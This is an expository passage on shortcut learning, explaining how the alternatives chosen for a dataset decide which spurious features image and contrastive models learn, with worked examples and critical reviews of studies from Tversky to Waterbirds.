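# How benchmark construction determines which spurious features models learn

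## Why a feature is useful only relative to the alternatives

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a task using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in their data, instead of the feature the task's designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collected examples from across the field under that name. In one, an image classifier recognises cows on grassland but fails when they appear elsewhere, because it has learned to detect grass. Such failures are hard to notice in advance, because grass still gives the right answer on test photographs from the same source as the training photographs.

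Grass predicts "cow" only because the other pictures in the collection mostly lack it. If those pictures showed sheep and horses in pastures, grass would not help a model identify the cows, even with the same cow pictures. Which features suffice for a task depends on what the model must distinguish the correct items from, and the people who build the dataset choose that.

A *label* is the answer that a dataset records for an item, such as "cow" for a photograph. A *feature* is any property of the item that a model could extract and use, such as an outline, a colour, the length of a sentence, or the word "not". A *core feature* is one that the designers intend the model to use, such as the animal's shape in the cow photograph. A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, predicts the label in a given dataset but stops doing so when someone collects or builds the data differently. The *alternatives*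 are the items from which a model must distinguish a correct item. They may be other classes in an image collection, negative examples in a set of molecules, wrong answers in a multiple-choice test, or the rejected responses in data that record which of two chatbot replies people preferred. A feature is *diagnostic* if it separates the correct items from a given set of alternatives, so whether a feature is diagnostic of cows depends on what the model must distinguish them from.

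### Ducks and other birds

Suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs of ducks, 90 of them with water in the background, and 100 photographs of other birds. The shortcut "water means duck" is right about 90 of the ducks. If the other birds are mostly garden birds and only 10 of them are on water, the shortcut is also right about 90 of those, so its accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90%. If the duck photographs stay the same but the other birds are gulls, coots and grebes, with 90 of them on water, the shortcut is right about only 10 of the other birds. Its accuracy falls to 100 out of 200, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

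The likelihood ratio expresses this in one number, the share of ducks photographed on water divided by the share of other birds photographed on water. With equal classes, a ratio of 9 means that nine out of ten photographs with water show a duck. A ratio of 1 means that water carries no information about the label.

| Other birds on water | Likelihood ratio of water | Accuracy of "water means duck" |
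|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 | 50% |

If a fraction *a* of the ducks and a fraction *b* of the other birds are on water, then water is *a*/*b* times as common among ducks as among the other birds. With equal numbers of ducks and other birds, the rule that a bird on water is a duck has accuracy (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. The duck pictures determine *a*, but whoever picks the other birds determines *b* and can make the cue excellent or worthless without changing the duck pictures.

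The usefulness of a core feature also depends on the alternatives. Webbed feet separate ducks from sparrows almost perfectly but hardly separate them from gulls, though they are equally part of a duck in both collections. A coot on a pond is a *hard negative*, an alternative made or chosen to closely resemble the correct item. Hard negatives remove easy cues, which may include some that the designers were happy for models to use.

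Putting too many of the other birds on water to remove the old shortcut can create a new one. If 99% of them are on water, dry land appears in 10% of the duck photographs and 1% of the rest, a ratio of 10 in favour of "duck". The new shortcut, "dry land means duck", applies to few pictures and is only 54.5% accurate over the whole set.

### Diagnosticity in human judgement

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that a feature's weight comes from its intensity and its diagnostic value. Intensity, such as the brightness of a light or the clarity of a picture, stays fairly stable across settings. Diagnostic value depends on the set of objects under consideration. In Tversky's example, the feature "real" has no diagnostic value among actual animals, because they all have it, but it becomes useful for sorting when the set also includes a centaur, a mermaid and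 a phoenix.

Tversky also argued that people group objects differently when the set changes, and he predicted that objects sharing the features behind the new grouping would then seem more alike. To test this, he gave two groups of 35 people a target country and three options, and asked which option was most similar to the target. When the options for Austria were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden, 36% Hungary and 15% Poland. The other group saw Norway instead of Poland, and 14% chose Sweden, 60% Hungary and 26% Norway. Replacing Poland with Norway therefore reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary. Austria was a striking case; the average shift across 20 such pairs of sets was 9 percentage points.

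A simpler explanation is that Norway may split the vote with Sweden. Evers and Lakens (2014) took this idea from earlier critics and tested it in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*. People who think Austria resembles a Scandinavian country have two to choose from in one set and one in the other, so Sweden loses choices even if nobody's sense of similarity has changed. Vote splitting could account for most of the drop in the Austria figures. Sweden and Norway together drew 40%, against 49% for Sweden alone, so if everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, only 9 of the 35 points Sweden lost, or about three people, remain unexplained.

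Ranking removes the ambiguity, because a split vote can change which option comes first but gives no one a reason to move Sweden from above Hungary to below it. Evers and Lakens ran four pre-registered studies, two with countries and two with the simple drawn faces Tversky had also used, and asked participants to choose one option and then rank them all. The choices shifted as Tversky had found, but by less, with a standardised effect size of 0.23. In the rankings the effect shrank to 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.25. The rankings in the two country studies shifted by −1.21 and +1.24 percentage points, which is effectively no shift. The rankings in one face study still shifted by 17.5 points, but those in the other, with Dutch students, shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Evers and Lakens could not say whether the exception was a fluke or a sign that the effect exists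 for features people can see directly.

Later findings are more complicated, but they do not support the original account. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022) proposed that the effect is hard to reproduce because an opposite effect competes with it. In their first experiment, 210 people chose which of three spirals was most similar in size to a target. When an added spiral was close in quality to an existing one, people chose the existing one less often, but when the added spiral was clearly worse than the one it resembled, they chose that one more often. Vote-splitting cannot explain the second result. Both of the paper's experiments counted choices, however, so the data do not settle what happens to rankings.

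So Tversky's principle contains two claims. It is logically true that a feature shared by every object cannot sort the objects, but the claim that people reweight features when the options change is empirical and has thin support. Only the logical claim applies to machine learning without further evidence. Experimenters have to test whether a particular model responds to a change of alternatives as the arithmetic would suggest.

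### What makes a model take the shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks (the shared datasets researchers use to compare models) but fails under more demanding conditions. A shortcut feature is a feature the rule relies on. In their account, a shortcut requires both an opportunity in the data and a learner that uses any feature that helps distinguish the classes.

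Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that sampling introduces, as when only the waterbird pictures happen to have a photographer's signature. The duck example partly involves both kinds. Ducks do live on water, but how strongly water correlates with the label "duck" depends on which other birds the collector sampled.

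The same is true of a medical case that Geirhos and colleagues describe. A model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could use the hospital's pneumonia rate to help predict the disease. If every hospital had contributed the same proportion of sick patients, the token would not have helped the model tell sick patients from healthy ones.

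Definitions differ on how predictive a spurious feature may be. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define the spurious attribute as non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, because the intended task determines what is spurious. Their view fits the duck example better. If every duck were on water and every other bird on land, water would predict the label without error. It would still be the wrong feature to learn for recognising ducks in a park, though it would be the right one for classifying habitats.

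Ordinary training adjusts a model until its average error on the training data is low. The model can use any feature that achieves this, because the procedure doesn't distinguish the intended feature from the others. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common measure of error for classifiers even encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. When several features would suffice, which one the model learns depends partly on how reliably each indicates the label (its *predictivity*) and how easily the model can extract it from the input (its *availability*).

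A low average error can hide groups of examples that a rule always gets wrong. When the task is to tell ducks from garden birds, the rule "water means duck" has an average error of 10%, but it is wrong about every duck on land and every garden bird on water. Ye and colleagues describe the usual way to measure such failures, which is to compute the error separately for each combination of label and spurious attribute and report the highest. This worst-group error is 100% for the water rule.

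### Alternatives in training and alternatives in a test

The alternatives in the training data affect what a model learns, while those in a test affect only what its score can show. Suppose a model that has learned the water rule from ducks and garden birds scores 90% on new photographs of them. A second model that has learned to recognise bills and bodies might score about the same. If gulls and coots replace the garden birds in the test, the first model drops to 50%, while the second may drop very little. To change the first model, one would have to put gulls and coots into its training data, where relying on water no longer lowers the error.

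Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in a toy dataset. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit any test set with the same arrangement, so such a test could not show which rule the network had learned. When the experimenters broke the link between location and class, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. This result depended on the network's design, since a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have learned this shortcut.

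One way to apply this is to build a *challenge set*, a test in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the test showed ducks on lawns and other birds on ponds, the water rule would score zero. A *minimal pair* is more precise. It consists of two items that differ in one small respect and have different labels, such as a photograph of a duck on a pond and a copy in which an editor has replaced the duck with a coot. The water is the same in both, so the water rule can't distinguish them. Both tools find only the shortcuts their makers thought to look for. For example, randomizing the sizes of the stars and moons would have made a pixel-counting rule fail, but the location rule would still have worked.

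### Four questions about any dataset

A common way to check whether a dataset contains a spurious cue is a *partial-input test*, in which a model gets too little of each item to do the task as intended. If a model still classifies birds with 90% accuracy when the birds are blanked out, it must be using the background. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) accept that a high score proves a dataset "cheatable" but warn that a low score does not prove the dataset is free of such cues. For example, suppose each item has two halves, each marked at random with a red or blue dot, and the right answer is "yes" if the dots match and "no" otherwise. A model that sees only one half does no better than chance, but a model that sees both can answer correctly by comparing the dots, without learning the intended task.

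Feng and colleagues found a real counterpart in SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. The task is to judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Earlier work had classified examples as "hard" if a model could not solve them from the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues also gave such a model trivial patterns from the premise, it solved 15% of the hard examples.

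A dataset can contain a cue that a model trained on it doesn't use. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports experiments that edited the context, which partial-input models never see, in SNLI and a related dataset. Models trained on the full input largely succeeded on examples where partial-input models fail by design, so they were often, though not always, using the context. A partial-input score is therefore a warning that models might rely on a cue. To show that a model does rely on it, an experimenter has to change the cue while holding the core feature fixed, or put the two in conflict, and observe the predictions.

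The clean way to test whether changing the alternatives changes a model's use of a feature is to train the same kind of model twice, with the same correct items but different alternatives, and compare the two on a common test. Where researchers have also changed the correct items or the amount of data, those changes may explain part of any difference. A harder test cannot answer the question, for the reason given above.

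The procedure used to create the alternatives can introduce a new cue. If an editor pastes coots into duck photographs, for example, the editing may leave a faint edge around each coot that separates the classes better than water did. Careful design doesn't always prevent this. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, was meant to close off shortcuts that the Turing test had left open. Geirhos and colleagues report that when language models began to do suspiciously well on it, closer scrutiny found more shortcut opportunities than its designers had foreseen.

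## Synthetic images in which every feature is known

Nobody can list every feature that separates the ducks in a photo collection from the other birds. Researchers who study how alternatives affect learning therefore often make their own images. They choose every colour, shape and texture, so they can check which of these a model has learned.

One such study, *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021), concerns *contrastive learning*, a way of training image models without labels. The model is given an image (the *anchor*) and trained to pick out a randomly altered copy of it (the *positive*) from among other images (the *negatives*). Since there are no class labels, the features that suffice for the task depend on how the copies differ from the negatives. Robinson, Sun and colleagues tested what a model learns when the negatives become harder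 to tell from the positive.

### The contrastive loss

The model is an *encoder*, a network that turns each image into a point on a sphere of radius 1. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their points, which is 1 if the points coincide, 0 if they lie at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Let *s*⁺ be the similarity between the anchor and the positive, and *s*₁ to *s*ₘ the similarities between the anchor and *m* negatives. The InfoNCE loss for one anchor is

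loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / ( exp(*s*⁺/τ) + exp(*s*₁/τ) + … + exp(*s*ₘ/τ) ) ]

The fraction works like the probability that the model picks the positive. If the positive and all the negatives are equally similar to the anchor, the fraction is 1/(*m* + 1), the same as guessing at random. The negative logarithm turns the fraction into a penalty that approaches zero as the fraction approaches 1. Training reduces the average penalty by moving the two copies of an image together and different images apart.

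The *temperature* τ controls how far the loss concentrates on negatives that resemble the anchor. Training pushes a negative away with a force proportional to exp(*s*/τ), where *s* is its similarity to the anchor. At a temperature of 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.9 gets about 6 times as much force as one with similarity 0. At 0.1, it gets about 8,100 times as much. A low temperature therefore makes the task harder, because the most confusing negatives dominate it.

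### Easy and hard negatives

The main test used Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images that Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen had built for earlier work. Each image has one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures, and there are 100 images of every combination. Robinson and colleagues trained encoders on these images without labels for any of the three features. They then froze each encoder and trained separate linear classifiers on its outputs to predict colour, shape and texture. High accuracy on this test, the *linear readout*, means that the outputs contain the feature in an easily usable form.

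Lowering the temperature made the task harder, as did raising β, a setting that gives more weight to negatives the encoder currently places close to the anchor. With easy negatives, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Making the negatives harder in either way improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

Colour had an advantage before training began, since the classifier could read it accurately even from an untrained encoder. Colour alone also distinguishes the anchor from nine out of ten random negatives. Once an encoder relies on colour, the negatives it still confuses with the anchor mostly share the anchor's colour, so giving those negatives more weight forces the encoder to use shape or texture.

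The β experiment is close to the clean test described earlier because it changes only the weight of the negatives. The temperature experiment is less clean because temperature also changes the weight of the positive pairs.

The same trade-off appeared in a second dataset, STL-digits, in which each image is a photograph of an object with nine copies of a handwritten digit laid over it. Harder negatives improved the readout of the object and worsened that of the digit. When the negatives were too easy, training removed information about the object, making its readout worse than that from an untrained network. This is *feature suppression*, in which a model fails to represent one predictive feature because another is enough for its training task.

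Across 33 encoders trained on Trifeature, those with a lower InfoNCE loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. This result calls for caution because the encoders came from the same experiments on difficulty. Robinson and colleagues also computed all the losses at a temperature of 0.5, which may favour encoders trained at a similar temperature, and those were the ones that relied on colour. Still, the encoder with the lowest loss would have been a poor choice for recognising shapes.

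### Why a shared feature disappears

It is clear why hard negatives would make an encoder learn shape, but less clear why they would also make it lose colour. Robinson and colleagues explain the second effect with two mathematical results about an idealised version of the task.

They suppose that each image *x* has several independent features, and write *z*ʲ for the value of feature *j*. An encoder *f* *suppresses* feature *j* if its outputs have the same distribution whatever the value of *z*ʲ. A classifier given only the outputs then can't predict the feature's value better than chance. The encoder *distinguishes* feature *j* if it always maps images with different values of *z*ʲ to separate regions of the sphere.

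As the number of negatives grows without limit, the InfoNCE loss, after subtracting a constant, splits into two terms:

(1/2τ) · E‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)‖² + E log E exp(*f*(*x*⁺)·*f*(*x*⁻)/τ)

E stands for an average, *x*⁺ for the positive and *x*⁻ for a random negative. The first term is zero when both copies of an image map to the same point. The second is smallest when the images spread evenly over the sphere.

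Proposition 1 assumes that the values of each feature are spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's outputs. Under this assumption, for any feature *j*, there is an encoder that suppresses *j* and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. The proof uses an encoder that outputs a single feature and ignores the rest.

For example, suppose every image shows an arrow with two independent features, its hue on a colour wheel and the direction it points. Both are angles, and the encoder outputs a point on a circle. An encoder that outputs the hue puts both copies of an arrow on the same point and spreads different arrows evenly around the circle. This gives the lowest possible loss, even though the encoder ignores direction. An encoder that outputs the direction and ignores the hue has the same loss.

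Robinson and colleagues conclude that feature suppression is built into the loss and need not come from poor training. This holds in their idealised setting, but Trifeature doesn't quite match it. In the idealised setting, hue can take any value on the wheel, so it identifies each arrow uniquely, whereas Trifeature has only ten colours. A tenth of the random negatives therefore share the anchor's colour, and an encoder that also used shape and texture could separate those and get a lower loss. Proposition 1 shows that suppression can occur even with perfect training, but it doesn't show that suppression on Trifeature happened for this reason.

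Proposition 2 concerns hard negatives. Suppose that the anchor, the positive and all the negatives always have the same values for a set of features *S*, though these values may differ between anchors. Under the same assumptions as before, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses *S*.

Suppose that a red arrow used as an anchor now comes only with red negatives, and a blue one only with blue negatives. An encoder that outputs only the hue puts all the red arrows on one point, so it can only guess which of them is the copy. To minimise the loss, the encoder must spread the red arrows evenly around the whole circle according to their direction, and do the same with every other hue. Every hue then covers the circle in the same way, so a point on the circle carries no information about the hue of the arrow that produced it. Colour is lost because any separation between red and blue arrows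 would leave less room to separate the red arrows from one another.

This result describes an extreme case, since the hard negatives in the experiments only tended to share the anchor's colour. It still correctly predicts that the feature the negatives share with the anchor gets worse as the others improve.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues then tried to make the task harder without sacrificing the features already learned. Their method, *implicit feature modification*, changes the encoder's outputs during training instead of the images. It moves the positive's point away from the anchor and the negatives' points towards the anchor, by an amount ε. In the loss, this subtracts ε from *s*⁺ and adds ε to each of the other similarities. The encoder trains on the average of the ordinary loss and this altered one. The altered loss is meant to weaken whichever feature currently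 separates the positive from the negatives, so that the encoder has to find others, and the ordinary loss is meant to preserve the original feature.

If ε is the same for all points, the altered loss is the ordinary loss with the negatives' part of the sum multiplied by exp(2ε/τ). For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55 at a temperature of 0.05. The encoder therefore has to separate the positive from the negatives by a wider margin, but no term in the formula targets a particular feature. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no immediate way to tell which features it removes.

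On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved the readout of the suppressed object features only slightly, but did not worsen the readout of the digits. The gains on real images were also small. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on ε. On lung scans, the share of variation the model explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but some of the other measures showed no statistically significant improvement.

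### When several features work equally well

The choice of negatives determines which features can solve a task, but often several can. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied which of these features a network learns. They named their design WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists ask people to sort cards by a rule and then change the rule.

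In the training images, all the features under study change together. For example, the first class might contain only small red circles, the second only medium-sized green triangles and the third only large blue squares. Colour, shape and size each predict the class perfectly, as does any combination of them. The test images contain every other mix of colour, shape and size. A network that puts a small blue triangle in the first class is using size, one that puts it in the second is using shape, and one that puts it in the third is using colour.

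Scimeca and colleagues labelled the full set of combinations by colour and measured the network's accuracy, then repeated the test on the same images with labels for shape and each of the other features. With *L* classes, a network that relies entirely on colour gets 100% under the colour labels and 1/*L* under each of the others. No network can score 100% on two features, because their labels conflict.

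They applied this to DSprites, simple drawn shapes to which they added colour, and to UTKFace, photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points. On DSprites, all three relied mainly on colour, with accuracy near 100% on the colour labels. Two scored 33.3% on the other features, which is chance with three classes. The third, a convolutional network (ResNet20), also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On the faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

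The order stayed the same when Scimeca and colleagues varied the dominant feature at random across the classes, so that it no longer predicted the label. The networks then relied on the next feature in the order, which was size on DSprites and gender on the faces, rather than using all the remaining features equally.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each feature. They trained versions of ResNet20 of different sizes and recorded how many adjustable parameters a network needed to learn each feature with less than 1% training error. A network needed about 1,200 for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that far more settings of a network's parameters correspond to simple rules than to complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

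The ranking fits the theory well, but the parameter count comes from the same type of network whose behaviour it is meant to explain, so it is partly another measure of how easily a ResNet learns the feature. The ranking may also depend on the values chosen for each feature. The colours were white, red, green and blue, which are easy to tell apart. Four similar shades of green might have given a different order, even though colour would still have predicted the class perfectly.

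### Predictivity against availability

In WCST-ML, all features are equally reliable, but in real data an easy feature often competes with a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets in which they could vary a feature's predictivity and availability separately.

Each item has a class *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a shortcut value *z*ₛ and a core value *z*꜀. These are drawn from normal distributions with variance 1 and means *y*μₛ and *y*μ꜀. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its value has the same sign as *y*, which increases as the mean moves away from zero. Predictivity is 85% when μ is 1.04 and 90% when μ is 1.28.

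The network never sees the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = αₛ*z*ₛ*w*ₛ + α꜀*z*꜀*w*꜀

where *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are fixed random directions and αₛ and α꜀ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Increasing αₛ makes the shortcut more available without making it any more reliable. Hermann and colleagues also had a second way to vary availability, which was to pass a feature through layers of a random network so that a model would have to undo the scrambling.

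To measure which feature a trained network used, they presented it with 900 combinations of the two values and recorded its decisions. The network's *reliance* is higher the more its decisions follow the sign of the shortcut value, and lower the more they follow the sign of the core value. Some reliance on the shortcut may be justified, since it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, which gives

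shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

This runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the network uses the shortcut more than its predictivity justifies.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks favoured the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and was 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature. The two values had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The optimal classifier for this data would weight the core value about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut value, but the trained networks showed a clear shortcut bias. The bias grew with the number of layers and was much smaller in networks with linear units than in those with the usual nonlinear ones.

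Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Under their measure of sensitivity, availability does not affect a linear network. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ, so a stronger signal can make up for lower reliability. By this formula, the 85% feature would overtake the 90% feature once it was about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation relies on several approximations, including one for the ReLU network, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact crossing point.

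In a version with pictures, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each object showed the value of one feature. Making an object larger made its feature more available. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the larger object's colour, even when it predicted the class less reliably than the smaller object's colour.

These results suggest that changing the alternatives may not stop a network from relying too heavily on a shortcut. In the duck example, choosing more waterbirds for the other class makes water a less reliable sign of a duck, but the water still fills as much of each picture as before. If the shortcut's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the network may still use it more than that accuracy justifies.

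### When training moves away from a shortcut

A network can change which feature it uses during training. Two theoretical papers from 2026 propose different explanations for when a network stops using a shortcut.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, attribute the change to weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step. They assume that a solution based on a shortcut needs larger parameters than one based on the core feature, so weight decay would slowly push the network from the shortcut solution to the core one. The delay should be proportional to log(*V*₁/*V*₂)/γ, where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the sums of the squared parameters in the shortcut and core solutions, respectively, and γ is the rate of shrinkage.

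The experimenters tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by adding a coloured border to each image. Each class had its own border colour, and they varied how often an image got its class's colour. They then tested the networks on images without borders.

| Training images with the border colour of their class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
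| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

When the shortcut predicted the label in every training image, the networks did no better than chance once it was removed. When 5% of the training images contradicted the shortcut, accuracy rose to 58.5%. This result shows how much a few exceptions can help, whether or not the theory is correct.

The evidence for the theory itself is weak. It predicts that networks will keep using the shortcut under weak weight decay and stop using it under moderate decay. Yet in the main experiment, accuracy without borders was 58–69% with weak decay and 55–58% with moderate decay. The predicted relation between the rate of decay and the delay did not appear on CIFAR-10 either. The paper is also inconsistent about its central assumption, since one passage attributes the early appearance of shortcuts to their need for *smaller* parameters. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures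 in which the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group was about 7–9% at every level of decay.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, emphasise randomness instead. They trained networks to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, using coloured images in which the colour usually predicts the answer. The networks learned the colour quickly and the digits only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, while training on smaller batches, which makes each step more random, reduced it.

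Li and colleagues model each training image as a player in a game. Each player pushes the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and pushes that reduce the image's own error become more common. They derive that training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. However, they assume that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, which may not be true of real networks, and that each image can support only one part at a time.

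Their definition of a shortcut is also very broad, because a "feature" can be any property with as many values as there are classes, including the classifier's own output. They prove that any classifier with an accuracy between 0 and 100% has a shortcut relative to the core feature, but the theorem doesn't show that every imperfect classifier relies on something a person would recognise as a shortcut, such as colour.

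### From drawn shapes to photographs

The makers of synthetic images know every feature because they put them there, but people who build datasets from photographs may not. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces, age, gender and ethnicity each predicted the class perfectly, and the networks classified new faces of the same kind correctly. Yet none of the three features fully accounted for their success, so the networks were apparently also using something the dataset did not label.

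Synthetic images also let an experimenter vary each feature independently. Robinson and colleagues could in principle compare a red striped square with a red striped circle, but a photographer can't change a duck's outline to a sparrow's without changing anything else. Features in photographs tend to occur together, so a negative that removes one cue may remove part of another. The proofs about suppression assume that features are independent, so they don't cover this case.

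The order in which networks learn features in drawings may not apply to other images. Colour is easy to learn when every object has one flat colour, but a real animal's colour varies with the light and the season. In the Trifeature experiments, the encoders always represented texture better than shape, and classifiers trained on photographs often show a similar preference. Results on the toy images alone could not have guaranteed this agreement.

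Some of the results roughly hold for photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet18 on Waterbirds while keeping the bird a 99% reliable sign of the class. As they made the background more reliable, the network became worse at classifying birds on the wrong background, and by much more than an optimal classifier would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the network's accuracy on those birds. This supports the idea that availability matters in photographs too. But the experimenters did not set the availability of a real background in advance, as they did with αₛ. They had to infer from the network's behaviour that the background was easier to use than the bird, and then test that inference by changing the pictures.

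## Object recognition: backgrounds, textures and the choice of classes

An image classifier picks its answer from a fixed list of classes. The standard list for ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of the research on object recognition, has 1,000 classes, including "tench" (a freshwater fish), "flamingo" and "book jacket". To label a tench correctly, a classifier needs only some property of the picture that occurs more often with tench than with the other 999 classes.

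Anglers like to pose holding up a tench. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) found that their classifiers often identified tench by fingers in front of a greenish background. Fingers would be much less useful for recognizing tench if ImageNet's classes were mainly fish that people pose with.

### How far small patches go

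Brendel and Bethge's classifiers, called BagNets, score each small square of an image separately for each of the 1,000 classes, then average the scores over all the squares and predict the class with the highest average. The average does not depend on where each square was, so BagNets cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. The method resembles a partial-input test, because each score depends on a fragment that is usually too small to show the object's outline.

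The images are 224 pixels on each side. With 33-pixel squares, each covering about 2% of the image, BagNets had the right class among their five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of the test images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. With 17-pixel squares, their top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about as good as that of AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012. Top-5 accuracy is lenient when many classes are similar. A patch of fur and an eye may narrow an animal down to a few breeds, which can be enough with five guesses.

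A BagNet's score shows that local features are enough for much of ImageNet, but other networks might still use the whole shape. To check this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled test images, keeping their local patterns but destroying the overall layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. The scrambling technique does not work on ResNets at all, and when Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small patches that mattered most to a BagNet, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16 but only to 0.37 in ResNet-152.

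Brendel and Bethge conclude that ImageNet does not require networks to learn more about objects, because local features are enough to solve it. Their evidence on the choice of classes is indirect, because they did not test what networks learn when the photographs stay the same but some classes are merged or divided more finely.

The list of classes is easier to change at test time. CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, can classify a picture using any list of names without further training. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports a test in which the only options were "crab" and "spider". CLIP got about 42% of the spiders on beaches right, which is worse than guessing. A beach is evidence for "crab", but it would probably have done little harm if the options had been "spider" and "typewriter".

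### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to control how well the background predicts the class. They started from a collection of bird photographs with an outline of each bird and grouped the species into "waterbirds" (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards) and "landbirds" (all the others). They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake or a forest. Because every bird was pasted, a visible edge around it would not reveal its class.

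In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The two classes and two kinds of background make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report the total number of images, 4,795, and the size of the smallest group. The sizes of the other three groups can be estimated from these figures and the 95% split.

| Group | Training images | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
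| Landbirds on land | about 3,490 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

A network that misclassified every waterbird on land and nothing else would still be right on nearly 99% of images like these, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. To measure it reliably, they put half of each class on each background in the test set. They then weighted the groups by their share of the training data to calculate average accuracy. A ResNet50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

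The network classified almost all the training images correctly, including those in the rarest group, but this accuracy did not carry over to new birds. A large network can memorise 56 unusual pictures without learning what the birds in them have in common.

Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent this with *group DRO*, a training method that minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. It gives more weight to the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, so that relying on the background no longer helps. The method worked well only when they also stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. When they ended training after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% with group DRO and 6.7% with ordinary training. With a strong penalty on large parameters, the figures were 84.6% and 21.3%. Group DRO requires a group label for every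 training image. These labels are easy to provide when the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves, but are rarely available otherwise.

CLIP shows a similar pattern without training on Waterbirds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Researchers still use the dataset to test ways of removing such associations. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a language model rates 4,096 components of CLIP by how closely they relate to backgrounds or locations, and the method switches off those with high ratings.

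### Texture, shape and the cue-conflict test

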